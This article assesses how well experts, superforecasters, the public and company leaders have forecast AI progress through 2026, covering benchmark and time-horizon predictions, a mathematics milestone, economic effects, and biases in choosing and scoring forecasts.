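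The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more revealing because they imply a rate. When the spring 2026 wave opened, the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, or one doubling every seven months. That was METR's long-run average and a sensible choice. But the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two answers together imply that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to around three years right after 2026.

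The public expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2037, while the superforecasters expected it in 2028. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours early in 2027, after less than 1.4 more doublings.

Experts don't usually explain why they expect trends to stop at about the point where their own forecast ends. Some may have thought that computing power would run short. But the pattern also appears when someone extrapolates a trend to predict next year's figure, then answers the long-range question from a general sense that human-like abilities are far off.

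The superforecasters have changed their forecasts more than the experts have. In the 2022 tournament they were much more sceptical than the experts, but by spring 2026 they expected both AGI and eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did. LEAP's forecasters also rate how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rating rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters became good at forecasting geopolitics by responding to evidence, and these revisions suggest that their poor record on AI came from a bad starting point that they have since partly corrected.

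### Todd's comparison of the groups

The most instructive part of the comparison that Todd published in October 2026 is his own record, because readers of his March 2025 article had accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too slow:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
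| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Past 3 hours by spring |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd gives two main reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one, and progress continued at the new rate. He also put too little weight on the chance that progress would speed up further. Ajeya Cotra made a similar compromise in her January 2026 forecast of time horizons, which proved too low within weeks. Averaging two rates is reasonable when a forecaster doesn't know which will hold, but the result is wrong in either case, and a wide range around it would have been more informative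 than the midpoint.

His second reason is that he misread the curve of benchmark scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, but it is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This is right in terms of odds, which roughly double from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% but rise by less than a quarter from 10% to 12%. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards, though he has had less than a year to test this.

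Company leaders were the only group Todd found mostly too optimistic. He thinks a forecaster who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well. He also rates the *AI 2027* scenario among the most accurate forecasts, although it too predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project has since raised its preliminary estimate of the actual pace to about 75% of the scenario's.

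### Mathematics

The largest miss on record was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a long-standing open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, in November 2026, less than two years after the survey.

Other groups did little better. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert in LEAP's first results gave a 20% chance that AI would even substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, gave his own version of the event a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a long gap between models doing well on hard problems with known answers and models having new ideas, but the gap was short. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw rapid progress.

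The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the same survey's 2042 date for HLMI, which covers proving theorems. The two dates are compatible only if respondents thought that machines better than any mathematician might still need another twelve years to solve a famous problem. More likely, many of them regarded a Millennium problem as the hardest thing they could imagine and gave it a late date for that reason. Moravec's flooded landscape, which puts theorem proving in the foothills, would have been a better guide.

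This is one failure, and singling out the most spectacular one makes the researchers look worse than they are on average. Nobody has yet compared the forecast dates with events for most tasks in the surveys, but one near-term estimate can be roughly checked. In 2023 the respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. By the end of 2025 a model had beaten the human expert average on RE-Bench, whose tasks include fine-tuning a language model.

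### Where the cautious forecasts were right

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd likewise wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

Large AI revenues are consistent with a small effect on GDP. Combined annualised revenue of $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic is about a third of 1% of American GDP, and the two companies could keep growing very quickly for a year or two before the effect was visible in national statistics. People who expect human-level AI early and people who expect it late made the same forecast, so its success is little evidence about which of them is right.

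Forecasts for 2030 disagree more sharply. The median LEAP expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by then, while some company leaders have warned of overall unemployment of at least 10–20%. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about economic growth. Under moderate AI progress, all the groups expected only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Even under rapid progress, hardly anyone outside the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. Klement suspects that people in the industry are partly promoting their own business. That is possible, but their optimistic forecasts of AI capabilities have been more accurate than anyone else's.

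Company leaders look much worse when someone holds them to their exact dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the loudest public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
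- Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Counting Altman's prediction as a miss is debatable, because programmers were already using coding agents by the end of that year. The sample is tiny and skewed toward rash predictions, because the site looks for attention-grabbing ones.

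The Ledger and Todd reach such different verdicts because they allow forecasts to be late by different amounts. Todd's rule allows a forecast up to three times its stated time. That makes fairly little difference for a six-month promise, but it would give Hinton's 2016 forecast until 2031. The rule was also fitted after the fact to eighteen months in which AI software did unusually well. It would have failed badly for driverless cars, where Brooks counted eighteen executives' predictions due by the end of 2025, none of which came true.

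The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, shows a similar pattern. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Counting partial hits as half, the predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would build and sell, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The authors say most of their misses were a matter of timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training one model within a year, but it took longer.

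A 48% hit rate doesn't measure calibration, because the report doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions. That rate would be poor for forecasts made with 80% confidence and excellent for long shots, which the authors say most of theirs were. They could have scored higher by predicting that nothing unusual would happen, as the no-change rule did in the tournament.

### Who chooses the questions, and who marks the answers

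Sarma and colleagues complain that AI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. The forecasts that have been scored cover at most three years, and most are about benchmarks. Benchmarks are convenient because they produce a number on a known date, but companies also train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI notes that some people's whole job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Few people are employed to raise a measure such as elderly people's satisfaction with care robots, and these surveys seldom include questions about robots.

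Many of the scorers also have a stake in the result. Todd was defending an article he had published. The AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, and worked with Epoch AI and AI Digest on the analysis of the 2025 survey, which was designed to track the worldview of *AI 2027*. Outcomes such as benchmark scores leave little room for bias, but the choice of which forecasts to revisit leaves more. The tournament is the least exposed to this selection bias, because the institute fixed the questions in 2022 and reported the climate results alongside the AI results.

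LEAP has had a different problem with its wording. Its first wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the closest match to what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, presented the answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and 28% of slow. A critic objected in the comments that someone certain that half the panel will choose "rapid" answers 50%, and so does someone who thinks it equally likely that all or none will. The institute has since reworded its report, although summaries such as Wladawsky-Berger's still use the original wording.

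The scenarios were also ambitious. Even the slow one had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots making coffee and unloading dishwashers in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress still had to choose it. One of the report's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds. That is true, but it means a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects a dishwasher robot or from someone who expects no progress at all. The benchmark questions don't have this problem, so the panel's misses on them still count.

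The correlations between accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions and beliefs about humanity's long-run risks were all close to zero. The results therefore didn't help the organisers judge whose long-term views to trust, as they had hoped to do. A better test comes in 2030, when more of the questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.
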